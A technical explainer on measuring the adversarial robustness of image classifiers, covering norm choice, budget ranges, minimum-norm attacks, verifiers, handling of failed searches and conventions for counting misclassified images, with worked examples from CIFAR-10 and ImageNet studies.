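The study was small, and its three participants all belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even without an attack, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the problem is likely to be worst for the models at the top of a leaderboard.

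Putting these limits on one axis shows how little of it is useful for comparison:

| ℓ∞ budget | What happens on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | About 7% of test images can already lose their class when the attacked network is very robust |
| 16/255 | Changes become visible |
| 27/255 | The two closest training images of different classes come into conflict |
| 30/255 | The class becomes hard to recognise |
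| 51/255 | Noise makes most images unrecognisable |
| about 128/255 | The attacker can turn every image grey |

The figure for 51/255 comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A comparison of CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ could sensibly end at 16/255 and should certainly end before 30/255. The evaluator can still run the attack at larger budgets to check that it works.

### Norms and human perception

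A deeper objection is that no ℓp norm measures what people notice. Göpfert and colleagues point out that the visibility of a change depends on the picture. Faint noise is invisible in a photograph of grass but stands out against a clear sky, even though its norm is the same in both. The norm can also be very large for a harmless change. Rotating a photograph slightly alters nearly every pixel value, but people still see the same picture.

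*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts that ℓp attacks are a poor match for real threats, but defends them for two reasons. Their exact definition makes careful work possible, and a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The second reason is convincing for an attacker who can edit the image file, since small ℓp changes are among the edits available, but much less so for one who can only put a sticker on a road sign.

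The reply also depends on the perturbation not changing the correct label. If an attack has turned a horse into something people call a dog, the network's answer of "dog" is not evidence of a weakness. The defence of ℓp norms is therefore strong at small budgets and weakens as the budget grows.

### What the norm does to a curve

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score w·x + b. It multiplies each number in the image x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. To change the label, the attacker needs a change δ that brings the score to zero, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

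|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. Since the attacker has to move the score by |w·x + b|, the change must have a size of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. The best change achieves exactly this, so

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

In the earlier example of a two-number cat picture, the weights of 3 and 4 have dual norms of 7 for an ℓ∞ attacker, 5 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ1. Dividing the score of 0.8 by these gives the distances worked out there. (The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the distance larger.)

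Only the denominator depends on the norm, and it is the same for every image, so changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve. In this example, going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies all distances by 7/5. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the factor ranges from 1, if only one weight is nonzero, to √3072, or about 55, if all the weights have the same magnitude.

A curved boundary has no single factor. Göpfert and colleagues demonstrate this with two-number inputs and a classifier whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Two such points are enough to see the effect:

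| Point | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

The shortest route to the boundary is straight up from (0, −1) and diagonal from (1.21, −0.46). Under ℓ2, the robustness curve for these two points drops from 100% to zero in one step, at a budget of 1. Under ℓ∞ it drops in two steps, at 0.71 and 1, and under ℓ1 it drops at 1 and 1.41. Rescaling the budget axis therefore cannot turn the ℓ2 curve into either of the others. The more vulnerable point also changes, from (1.21, −0.46) under ℓ∞ to (0, −1) under ℓ1.

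What does hold for every classifier is a chain of inequalities. For any change δ to an image with n numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

Göpfert and colleagues give this chain correctly, but a later line in their paper reverses the inequality, stating ‖x‖ₚ ≤ ‖x‖∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, so at the same numerical budget the ℓ∞ attacker has the most freedom. Robust accuracy at a given ε is therefore lowest under ℓ∞ and either stays the same or rises from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 and from ℓ2 to ℓ1.

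They infer that showing robustness under ℓ∞ is enough to show it under any other norm. This is true when the budgets are numerically equal, but the budgets used in practice are far from equal. A CIFAR-10 model that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes of only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the reference budget of 0.5. Conversely, withstanding every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to about 2.3/255 under ℓ∞. The ℓ1 reference budget that Scionis and colleagues use, 12, lets the attacker turn four black pixels white or shift every colour value by one step.

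In some norms, the budget also depends on image size. If an attacker changes each of an image's n values by the same amount s, the change has an ℓ∞ size of s for any n, but an ℓ2 size of s√n. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) therefore scales the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 roughly with the square root of the number of values. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its budget is 7 times as large, or 3.5.

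### The same models under four norms

Changing the norm can reorder a leaderboard completely. Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under the whole curve, separately for each norm. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
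| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 is the best model under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. C10 and C11 share a network design, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from training. Even training against three norms at once did not make C9 perform well under every norm.

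Some of these ranks exaggerate the differences between models. Under ℓ2, the models ranked 6th to 16th have very similar areas, and C6 and C8 have almost the same robust accuracy at the reference budget of 0.5 (62.7% and 62.2%). They differ much more in the other norms. Under ℓ∞ at a budget of 8/255, C6 has a robust accuracy of 66.7% and C8 has 35.7%. Under ℓ1 at a budget of 12, C6 has 7.8% and C8 has 51.7%. Someone who chose C6 from an ℓ∞ leaderboard would therefore have very little protection against an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels.

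The ImageNet ranks are much steadier. I4, I9 and I10 are among the top four models under all four norms. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ changes, so they provide no evidence of how a different training norm would affect the ranks. Ranks can still shift among models trained in the same norm. Among the twelve CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ∞ changes, C6 falls from first under ℓ∞ to tenth under ℓ2, although the areas there are close.

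Göpfert and colleagues advise choosing the norm that best represents the changes a model has to withstand. ℓ∞ suits faint changes across a whole picture, and ℓ0 or ℓ1 suits changes concentrated in a few places. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of change an attacker would use needs a curve for each, with its own range of budgets.

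## Measuring the distance for each input

After choosing a norm and a range, the evaluator has to find the minimal adversarial distance of every test image. The evaluator can use an attack, which searches for a change that causes a misclassification, or a verifier, which tries to prove that no such change exists within a given budget. Attacks need much less computation and can handle much larger networks. Neither method usually gives the exact distance, since attacks tend to overestimate it and verifiers tend to underestimate it.

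### Searching for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The evaluator runs it once on each image, sorts the resulting distances and reads off the robust accuracy at every budget.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack of this kind, FMN, for all four norms. It uses the margin L, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. L is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it misclassifies it. A backward pass gives the gradient ∇L, which is how fast L changes with each pixel value.

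FMN starts from the unmodified image and keeps track of a change δ and a limit ε on its size. It then repeats four steps:

1. If it has not found an error yet, it treats the decision boundary as flat and sets ε to the estimated distance, ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q. This is the formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights.
2. If it has already found an error, it lowers ε by a small percentage when the current image is on the wrong side of the boundary, and raises ε by a small percentage when it is not.
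3. It moves δ in the direction that lowers L fastest, then cuts δ back to fit within ε and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. If the new δ causes an error and is smaller than any harmful change so far, it saves δ.

For the two-number cat picture, the first estimate under ℓ2 is 0.8/5 = 0.16, which is the exact distance because that classifier's boundary is straight. A network's boundary bends, so the first estimate is usually wrong, and the image then moves back and forth across the boundary. Suppose FMN finds an error with a change of size 0.030 while the percentage is 10%. It lowers the limit to 0.027, and if the network then labels the image correctly, it raises the limit again. The percentage shrinks over the run, so the limit changes less at each step and the search settles.

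FMN ends at a local minimum, where no small adjustment makes the perturbation smaller, but a smaller one may exist in another direction. Evaluators therefore run the attack from several random starting points, or target each wrong class in turn, and keep the smallest perturbation found. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, random starting points can reduce the distance by about 10%.

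Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, a fixed-budget attack included in AutoAttack, into a similar attack called APGDmin. APGDmin gets its first radius from the same flat-boundary estimate. It shrinks the radius towards the smallest harmful change found so far after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best adversarial example it has found.

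An attack can also start on the wrong side of the boundary. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, take the nearest image that the network labels differently from the original and use a binary search along the line between the two to find the boundary. From there, their attack moves towards the original image while staying close to the boundary, where they expect the gradient to be most reliable.

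A poor implementation of any of these searches can lose the best image found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that many implementations return the last image visited, which is not necessarily the best one. If the attack swings back and forth across the boundary, the last image may not even cause an error. Their benchmark for comparing attacks saves the best image instead.

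### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD either finds an error within the budget or doesn't. To draw a curve with it, the evaluator can run it once at each budget on a grid. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a binary search for each image as an alternative that takes less compute.

Suppose the grid runs from 1/255 to 15/255 in steps of 1/255, and the smallest perturbation that causes an error on some image has size 5.3/255. The search starts at the midpoint, 8/255, where a good attack succeeds. The attack then fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255. After four runs, the evaluator knows the distance is between 5/255 and 6/255, whereas testing the full grid would take fifteen runs. The evaluator records 6/255, or the exact size of the successful perturbation if that is smaller.

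Binary search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This assumption fails for the networks with epsilon overfitting, one of which FGSM fooled far more often at 3/255 than at 5/255. If a binary search with FGSM started at 5/255, the attack would usually fail there, and the search would move to larger budgets without testing 3/255. Testing a grid of budgets would have revealed the problem, so it is worth the extra computation on at least a small sample of images.

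Running an attack separately at each budget can take a lot of computation. The figures that Scionis and colleagues report imply that AutoAttack makes nearly 9,800 passes through the network for each image it cannot break, because all four of its attacks run to the end. Easily broken images need only about 200. If half the images survive on average across ten budgets, a ten-point curve takes about 50,000 passes per image. Their largest set of minimum-norm attacks takes 12,000 passes per image and gives a distance for every image. To compare the two methods over the whole range of budgets, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and join the points with straight lines.

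### Proving a distance with a verifier

A verifier can prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget, which a failed attack cannot do. *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, calls a verifier complete if every image it fails to certify has an adversarial example within the budget. An incomplete verifier may also fail to certify images that have none.

Complete verification is NP-complete, so every known method can take extremely long in the worst case. *SoK* explains that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to prove even a fixed fraction of the distance that a complete verifier can.

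A verifier tests one budget at a time, so measuring an image's distance with one also requires a search. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues look for each image's critical ε, the largest budget at which the verifier proves that the image stays correctly classified. For twelve small MNIST networks, they searched over 200 ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, and gave the verifier one hour for each query.

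Ordinary binary search needs at most eight queries for 200 values if every query gives an answer. A query that runs out of time doesn't show whether to go up or down, and the search has spent an hour on it. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which runs k queries at once. With k = 2, it works as follows:

1. Divide the remaining range into three equal parts and start a query at each dividing point, a and b, where a is the smaller budget.
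2. If the verifier proves that b is safe, a must be safe too. Stop the query at a and search above b.
3. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at a, the same example fits within b. Stop the query at b and search below a.
4. If one query finishes without settling the other, leave the other running and start a new query in the middle of the range that remains.
5. Stop when a safe budget and an unsafe one are next to each other.

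The table gives the average costs per image on the training images.

| Queries run at once (k) | Queries per image | CPU seconds | Elapsed seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

All five settings gave the same distances. Running two queries at a time (k = 2) instead of one cuts the waiting time by almost a third but takes a quarter more computation. At k = 2, each image takes about three and a half CPU-hours, so the experiment's 1,147 pairs of a training image and a network needed about 4,000 CPU-hours, even though the networks were small and only classified handwritten digits.

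On CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues ran a stronger verifier on graphics processors, with ordinary binary search. Every query failed for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network. The results the verifier did get were often imprecise. For one PGD-trained network, the average gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest budget with a known error was 0.046, or nearly 12/255, which is wider than the reference budget itself.

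Verifiers have improved, but verification is still hard at large budgets. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents an ℓ0 verifier with a time limit of half an hour per image on most networks. It verified 99.8% of the candidate cases when the attacker could change three pixels, and 86.6% at five pixels. Evaluators have to rely on attacks for the large networks on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### The true curve lies between two measured ones

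If an attack finds a harmful change of size 6/255, the minimal adversarial distance is at most 6/255. It may be smaller, but it can't be larger. If a verifier proves that an image is safe at 4/255, the distance is more than 4/255. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes attacks and verifiers in the same way, as sources of upper and lower bounds. At every budget, it follows that

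robust accuracy from a verifier ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy from an attack

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives lower and upper bounds on a network's adversarial error. The lower bound counts the images for which an adversarial example was found, and the upper bound counts all images except those proven robust.

Nearly all the curves in the comparisons above come from attacks, so they lie on or above the true ones. How far above can differ between networks, which can affect their ranking. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the older Carlini–Wagner attack had given a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24, but the attack introduced by Brendel and colleagues lowered it to 1.15. The older attack had made the network look almost three times as robust as it was. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training, the new attack only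 lowered the median from 0.75 to 0.72.

Since every attack gives an upper bound, the best estimate for an image is the smallest distance any attack found. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking this minimum for each image rather than averaging each attack's results and picking the worst average. Different attacks may fail on different images, so the combined curve can be lower than any single attack's curve.

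The Attack Optimality Index measures how close one attack comes to this combined curve, which is built from the smallest distances found by a pool of attacks. The index is 1 if the attack's own curve matches the combined curve at every budget, and it falls towards 0 as the attack's curve rises above it. A score of 1 does not rule out a smaller distance that every attack in the pool missed.

The same attack can vary in strength between implementations. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that APGD scores 90.9% on this index for CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Anyone who publishes a curve should therefore name the software and its settings as well as the attack.

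### Failed attacks and time-outs

Sometimes a search doesn't find the distance for an input and gives only a limit on it. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, and the evaluator should record the limit.

| Result for one image | What to record |
|---|---|
| An attack finds an error at 6/255 | Distance at most 6/255 |
| An attack with a cap of 16/255 finds no error | No error found up to 16/255 |
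| A verifier proves 4/255 safe, times out at 5/255 and 6/255, and finds an error at 7/255 | Distance above 4/255 and at most 7/255 |
| A verifier times out on every query | Distance above 0, with no upper limit |

Leaving out the inputs on which the attack fails distorts the curve. Suppose an attack with a cap of 16/255 finds errors for 60 out of 100 images, so measured robust accuracy at 16/255 is 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the other 40 images, the curve reaches zero by 16/255, and a fairly robust model looks weak. Entering 16/255 as the distance for those 40 images is also wrong. The curve is then correct below the cap but drops to zero at the cap, and the mean distance is too small. The evaluator should count the 40 images as surviving at every budget up to 16/255 and end the curve there.

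If the attack succeeds on at least half of the images, the median distance is known regardless of the distances for the rest. If it succeeds on fewer than half, there is no median to report. Brendel and colleagues leave gaps in their results for attacks that succeeded on too few images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts a cap on the distance if the evaluator states it.

Time-outs also need careful handling. Bosman and colleagues record the largest budget proved safe, even when the verifier left several larger ones unresolved, so their curve tends to underestimate robustness. They also record the smallest budget with a known error, which shows readers the range of uncertainty. On the twelve MNIST networks, time-outs and crashes widened this range in only 2.6% of cases. For one adversarially trained convolutional network on the same data set, they widened it for every test image.

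Bosman and colleagues considered replacing unsolved images with ones the verifier could handle, but decided against it because this would favour easily verified images. Dropping unsolved images has the same effect. For a CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, the verifier made no progress on 29 of 47 images, and a curve for the other 18 would be poor evidence of the network's robustness. The verifier left only 30% of images unsolved for the same design with standard training, so dropping unsolved images would also mean comparing the two networks on different sets of images.

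### Checking the attack

The checks mentioned earlier, that accuracy falls as the budget grows and that it eventually reaches zero, work well for a fixed-budget attack. With a minimum-norm attack, the first check can't reveal a bad attack, because a curve drawn from a sorted list of distances never rises. The second check still applies, since an attack with no cap on the distance should find an error for every image.

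*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack has converged. If the attack then finds more errors, the evaluator should keep adding steps until the result stops changing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient-based attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, show what can happen without this check. They took 42 pretrained networks for photographs, fitted each with a new final layer, and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. ViT-B/16 kept the right label on 60.1% of its correctly classified images after 10 steps of PGD, but on only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points between 10 and 200 steps, while 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20.

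The scores at 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse, as their rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. An unfinished attack can therefore rank models incorrectly, and it could also create a false crossing or hide a real one. Stopping early is very tempting because the longer attack raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

Adversarially trained models seem to give steadier results under ℓ∞. When Scionis and colleagues tripled the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000, robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ reference budget fell by no more than 0.6 points on any of their 30 defended models.

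More steps don't help if the gradient points in the wrong direction, which some defences cause deliberately or by accident. To catch this, the evaluator can add an attack that doesn't use the gradient. Such an attack should normally do worse, so if it finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed, the gradient is probably misleading and the measured distances are too large.

### AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles

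Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack raised the Attack Optimality Index most per pass. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The 4,000-pass ensemble for ℓ∞ consists of 3,200 passes of APGDmin and a single 800-pass run of FMN.

The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 models at the reference budgets. A stronger attack finds more errors, so it gives a lower robust accuracy.

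| Norm | AutoAttack's passes per image | Models on which the ensemble was at least as strong | Ensemble's average robust accuracy, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 219 to 3,682 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 372 to 7,006 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 192 to 6,691 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ2, the standard test, AutoAttack, misses a noticeable number of errors. It gives the ImageNet model I3 a robust accuracy of 20.3%, which the ensemble lowers to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-pass ensemble is at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the reference budget, but over the whole curve the 12,000-pass ensemble does at least as well on 10 of the 13 models.

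An evaluator can combine the ensemble with AutoAttack. If the smallest harmful change the ensemble finds for an image is 9/255 but AutoAttack finds an error at 8/255, the distance is at most 8/255. Running AutoAttack at the reference budget therefore makes the published score at least as strict as the leaderboard's, and the ensemble supplies the rest of the curve.

AutoAttack also includes Square, an attack that does not use gradients, which is an advantage these results don't measure. All the attacks in the ensembles use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that the ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide the gradient. An evaluator should not rely on the ensembles alone for a new and unusual defence.

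### Rejecting a model early

Adding passes to an attack can only lower the curve, so a short test is sometimes enough to reject a model. Scionis and colleagues imagine an evaluator who has measured an existing model, A, with 12,000 passes per image and is considering a replacement, B. The evaluator first runs the 4,000-pass ensemble on B, with the same images and norm. If B's curve already lies below A's at every budget, the evaluator can reject B without running the remaining 8,000 passes. If B's curve lies above A's or close to it, more passes might still bring it down, so the evaluator has to continue.

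They apply the rule to C9 and C6 under ℓ∞. C9's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below C6's after 12,000, so they reject C9 with a third of the full computation.

The rule compares B with A's measured curve, but A's true curve may be lower too. Suppose that at some budget A's measured accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%. A better attack could reduce A to 45% and leave B at 50%, which would make B the more robust model at that budget. The rule guarantees only that more passes of the same ensemble on B won't raise B's curve above the one already measured for A.

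A reversal between C6 and C9 is very unlikely, because they are about 30 points apart at 8/255 and tripling the passes hardly changed any defended model's accuracy there. But ViT-B/16 lost more than 50 points when its attack became stronger, so a wide gap is not enough if the attack on A was poor. The attack on A should pass its checks before anyone uses A's curve to reject other models. Proving that A is better would require a verified curve for A that lies above B's attack curve, which verifiers cannot yet provide for networks as large as C6.

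## Counting inputs the model already misclassifies

A classifier may mislabel some test images even without any perturbation. The minimal adversarial distance of such an image is zero by definition, but many papers treat it differently, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models. It can also affect many images. For example, the eight CIFAR-10 classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested had clean accuracies between 66.3% and 94.1%, so the least accurate mislabeled about a third of the unmodified images.

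### Three conventions

If a classifier correctly labels M of the N images in a test set when there is no attack, its clean accuracy is M/N.

The first convention gives every misclassified image a distance of zero and keeps it in the count. This produces robust accuracy as defined earlier:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

The curve starts at the clean accuracy. Göpfert and colleagues define their robustness curve this way.

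The second convention leaves the misclassified images out:

s(ε) = (number of correctly classified images with d(x) > ε) / M

This curve starts at 100% for every model. Dong and colleagues use the same denominator, M, for the attack success rate, which is 1 − s(ε). Bosman and colleagues also include only images that the network labels correctly in their distributions of critical ε.

Both formulas count the same images in the numerator, because a misclassified image never has a distance above ε. It follows that

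s(ε) = ρ(ε) / ρ(0)

Leaving the errors out therefore stretches each model's curve upwards until it starts at 100%, and the least accurate models get the largest stretch.

The third convention ignores the true label. It measures how large a change it takes to alter the classifier's own answer, right or wrong:

m(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Göpfert and colleagues call the resulting curve the margin curve. They plot the share of images with m(x) at most ε, which starts at zero, so the share of images that keep their label starts at 100%.

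m(x) equals d(x) for a correctly classified image, but for a misclassified one m(x) is the distance to the edge of the wrong class's region. If the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the smallest change that alters the label may well change it to "cat", in which case the margin curve counts a correction as a failure.

The share of images that keep their label is never below robust accuracy. The gap between them equals the clean error at a budget of zero, and it narrows as the budget grows and misclassified images lose their wrong labels. For a classifier with almost no clean errors, the two curves nearly coincide. Otherwise, the margin curve can't be calculated from the other two, because it depends on distances that they don't use.

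### The ten images again

Models A and B from the ten-image example have clean accuracies of 90% and 60%. The table gives their median and mean distances, in units of 1/255, under the first two conventions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median, errors count as zero | 5.5 | 5 |
| Mean, errors count as zero | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Median, errors left out | 6 | 8 |
| Mean, errors left out | 6.0 | 7.3 |

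Model A is ahead of model B on both measures when misclassified images count as distance zero, but behind on both when those images are excluded. The distances of the correctly classified images do not change. Excluding the errors only removes one zero from A's average and four from B's.

The curves change in the same way:

| Budget (in units of 1/255) | A, all images | B, all images | A, errors left out | B, errors left out |
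|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 30% | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

When all images are counted, A leads at every budget below 4/255 and again at 5/255. When images that were already misclassified before perturbation are excluded, B leads from 2/255 until 9/255, and the curves no longer cross at 7/255.

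A model loses its lead in this way whenever its robust accuracy exceeds the other model's by a smaller factor than its clean accuracy does. At 5/255, A's robust accuracy is 1.25 times B's and its clean accuracy is 1.5 times B's, so B has the higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy.

This also happens with real models. The table applies the division to the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the RobustBench paper.

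| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy with errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.23% | 66.58% | 72.2% |
| Second | 91.10% | 65.88% | 72.3% |
| Third | 88.50% | 64.64% | 73.0% |

The order is reversed. The differences are small, but so are those that decided the original ranking. Someone promoting the third entry could truthfully report that it keeps a larger share of its correct answers than either of the other two.

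### How errors raise the score

Suppose we damage model A so that it misclassifies the three images at distances 2, 3 and 4 without an attack. Its accuracy is then lower at budgets below 4/255 and no higher at any other. But its mean distance with errors left out rises from 6.0 to 7.5, because the mean now excludes those three low-distance images. If errors count as zero, the mean correctly falls from 5.4 to 4.5.

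A model's errors probably don't fall on images at random. If they did, leaving out the misclassified images would not change its average distance much. Bosman and colleagues found that critical ε values for the same image generally correlate strongly across networks, although less so on test images than on training images, so an image that one network barely gets right tends to be fragile on others too. They could only measure this on correctly classified images, but it seems likely that a better network often has a small distance on the images a weak network gets wrong. Those small distances lower the better network's average, while the weak network's average leaves those images out.

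Leaving out misclassified inputs also means that each model's average comes from a different set of images, as Bosman and colleagues note about their own data. They took the first 100 MNIST images from the training set and the first 100 from the test set, and for each network kept only the images it labelled correctly. The twelve networks had test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. Of the 1,200 pairs of a network and a test image, 1,154 remained, so the problem is small for most of the networks, but the least accurate one probably lost about a quarter of its test images.

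As an extreme example, a program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image has a clean accuracy of 10%, and no attack can change its answer. If the images it misclassifies are left out, its robustness curve stays at 100% at every budget, and so does its margin curve. The program's poor performance shows up only under the first convention, which counts those images as errors and gives a robust accuracy of 10% at every budget.

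Göpfert and colleagues draw both kinds of curve for a less extreme example from "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy." Each input is a list of numbers, and the label is +1 or −1. The first number is also +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. The others are very noisy but lean slightly towards the label on average. One classifier uses only the first number, and the other averages the rest.

Suppose the first number matches the label 95% of the time, and the 1,000 noisy numbers each lean toward the label by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The averaging classifier then has a clean accuracy of 99.9%, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the average by the full budget, so its robust accuracy is almost zero at a budget of 0.2. The classifier that uses only the first number keeps its 95% up to a budget of 1. The two robust accuracy curves cross at about 0.05, so the averaging classifier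 is the better choice for someone who expects only tiny changes. If the curves leave out inputs that each classifier already misclassifies, the first-number classifier stays at 100% up to a budget of 1 and never trails, because the graph no longer shows the averaging classifier's only advantage, its higher clean accuracy.

Curves that leave out inputs the model already misclassifies therefore can't support the crossing check described earlier. That check showed that the curves for TRADES and the adversarially trained network cross in Dong and colleagues' figures. Once both curves start at 100%, the same figures show only that TRADES is ahead at 8/255, by 11.6 points instead of 8.5.

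Robust training makes the problem worse, since it often lowers accuracy on clean images. In Dong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the network with standard training scored 92.6% on clean images, TRADES 84.9% and a defence with provable guarantees 66.3%. Leaving out the images a model already misclassifies hides this loss and raises the score most for the defence that lost the most accuracy.

### Wrong answers that are hard to change

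The margin convention can favour an inaccurate model even more, because the mean margin rises when wrong labels survive larger changes. Suppose model B's four misclassified images keep their wrong labels up to changes of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and A's one misclassified image keeps its wrong label up to 3. B's mean margin is then 7.4 and A's is 5.7.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this convention for DeepFool. They divide the ℓ2 size of each change by the ℓ2 size of the image and average the results over the whole test set. In two of their three data sets, the less accurate network comes out as the more robust one:

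| Data set | Network | Clean error | Average relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NIN | 11.5% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 |

More than two fifths of the distances in CaffeNet's average measure the perturbation needed to change an answer that was already wrong. Including such distances probably isn't what put CaffeNet ahead. If misclassified images have the same average distance in both networks, counting them as zero would reverse the order only if that average were above 0.007, more than two and a half times CaffeNet's overall average. The size of the lead is less certain. If misclassified images have the same average distance as the rest within each network, counting them as zero would cut CaffeNet's advantage from 42% to 19%.

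The margin curve's one advantage is that it needs no labels, so an evaluator can compute it for a large collection of unlabelled photographs or for images whose correct label is in dispute. It then measures how stable the classifier's answers are and should be called a stability curve.

### When to leave errors out

Leaving errors out is useful for measuring the chance that an attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Model B loses none of its correct answers until 5/255, while A has lost a third of its own by 4/255. That might matter to an engineer who expects to fix B's ordinary errors with more training data, though the new correct answers might not be as robust as the old ones.

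The case for excluding these inputs is much stronger when the aim is to test an attack. A program that returned every image unchanged would seem to fool CaffeNet on 42.6% of ImageNet, because CaffeNet already misclassifies that share. Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had initially classified correctly. They explain that its fairly low accuracy would otherwise have made their attack look better than it was.

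Cinà and colleagues remove the misclassified images by subtraction when they compute local optimality, their score for how close one attack comes to the combined curve of all the attacks they tested. They take ε₀ to be the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and compute

local optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

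The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Images with a distance of zero add nothing to this area or to the area under either curve, so they don't affect the score.

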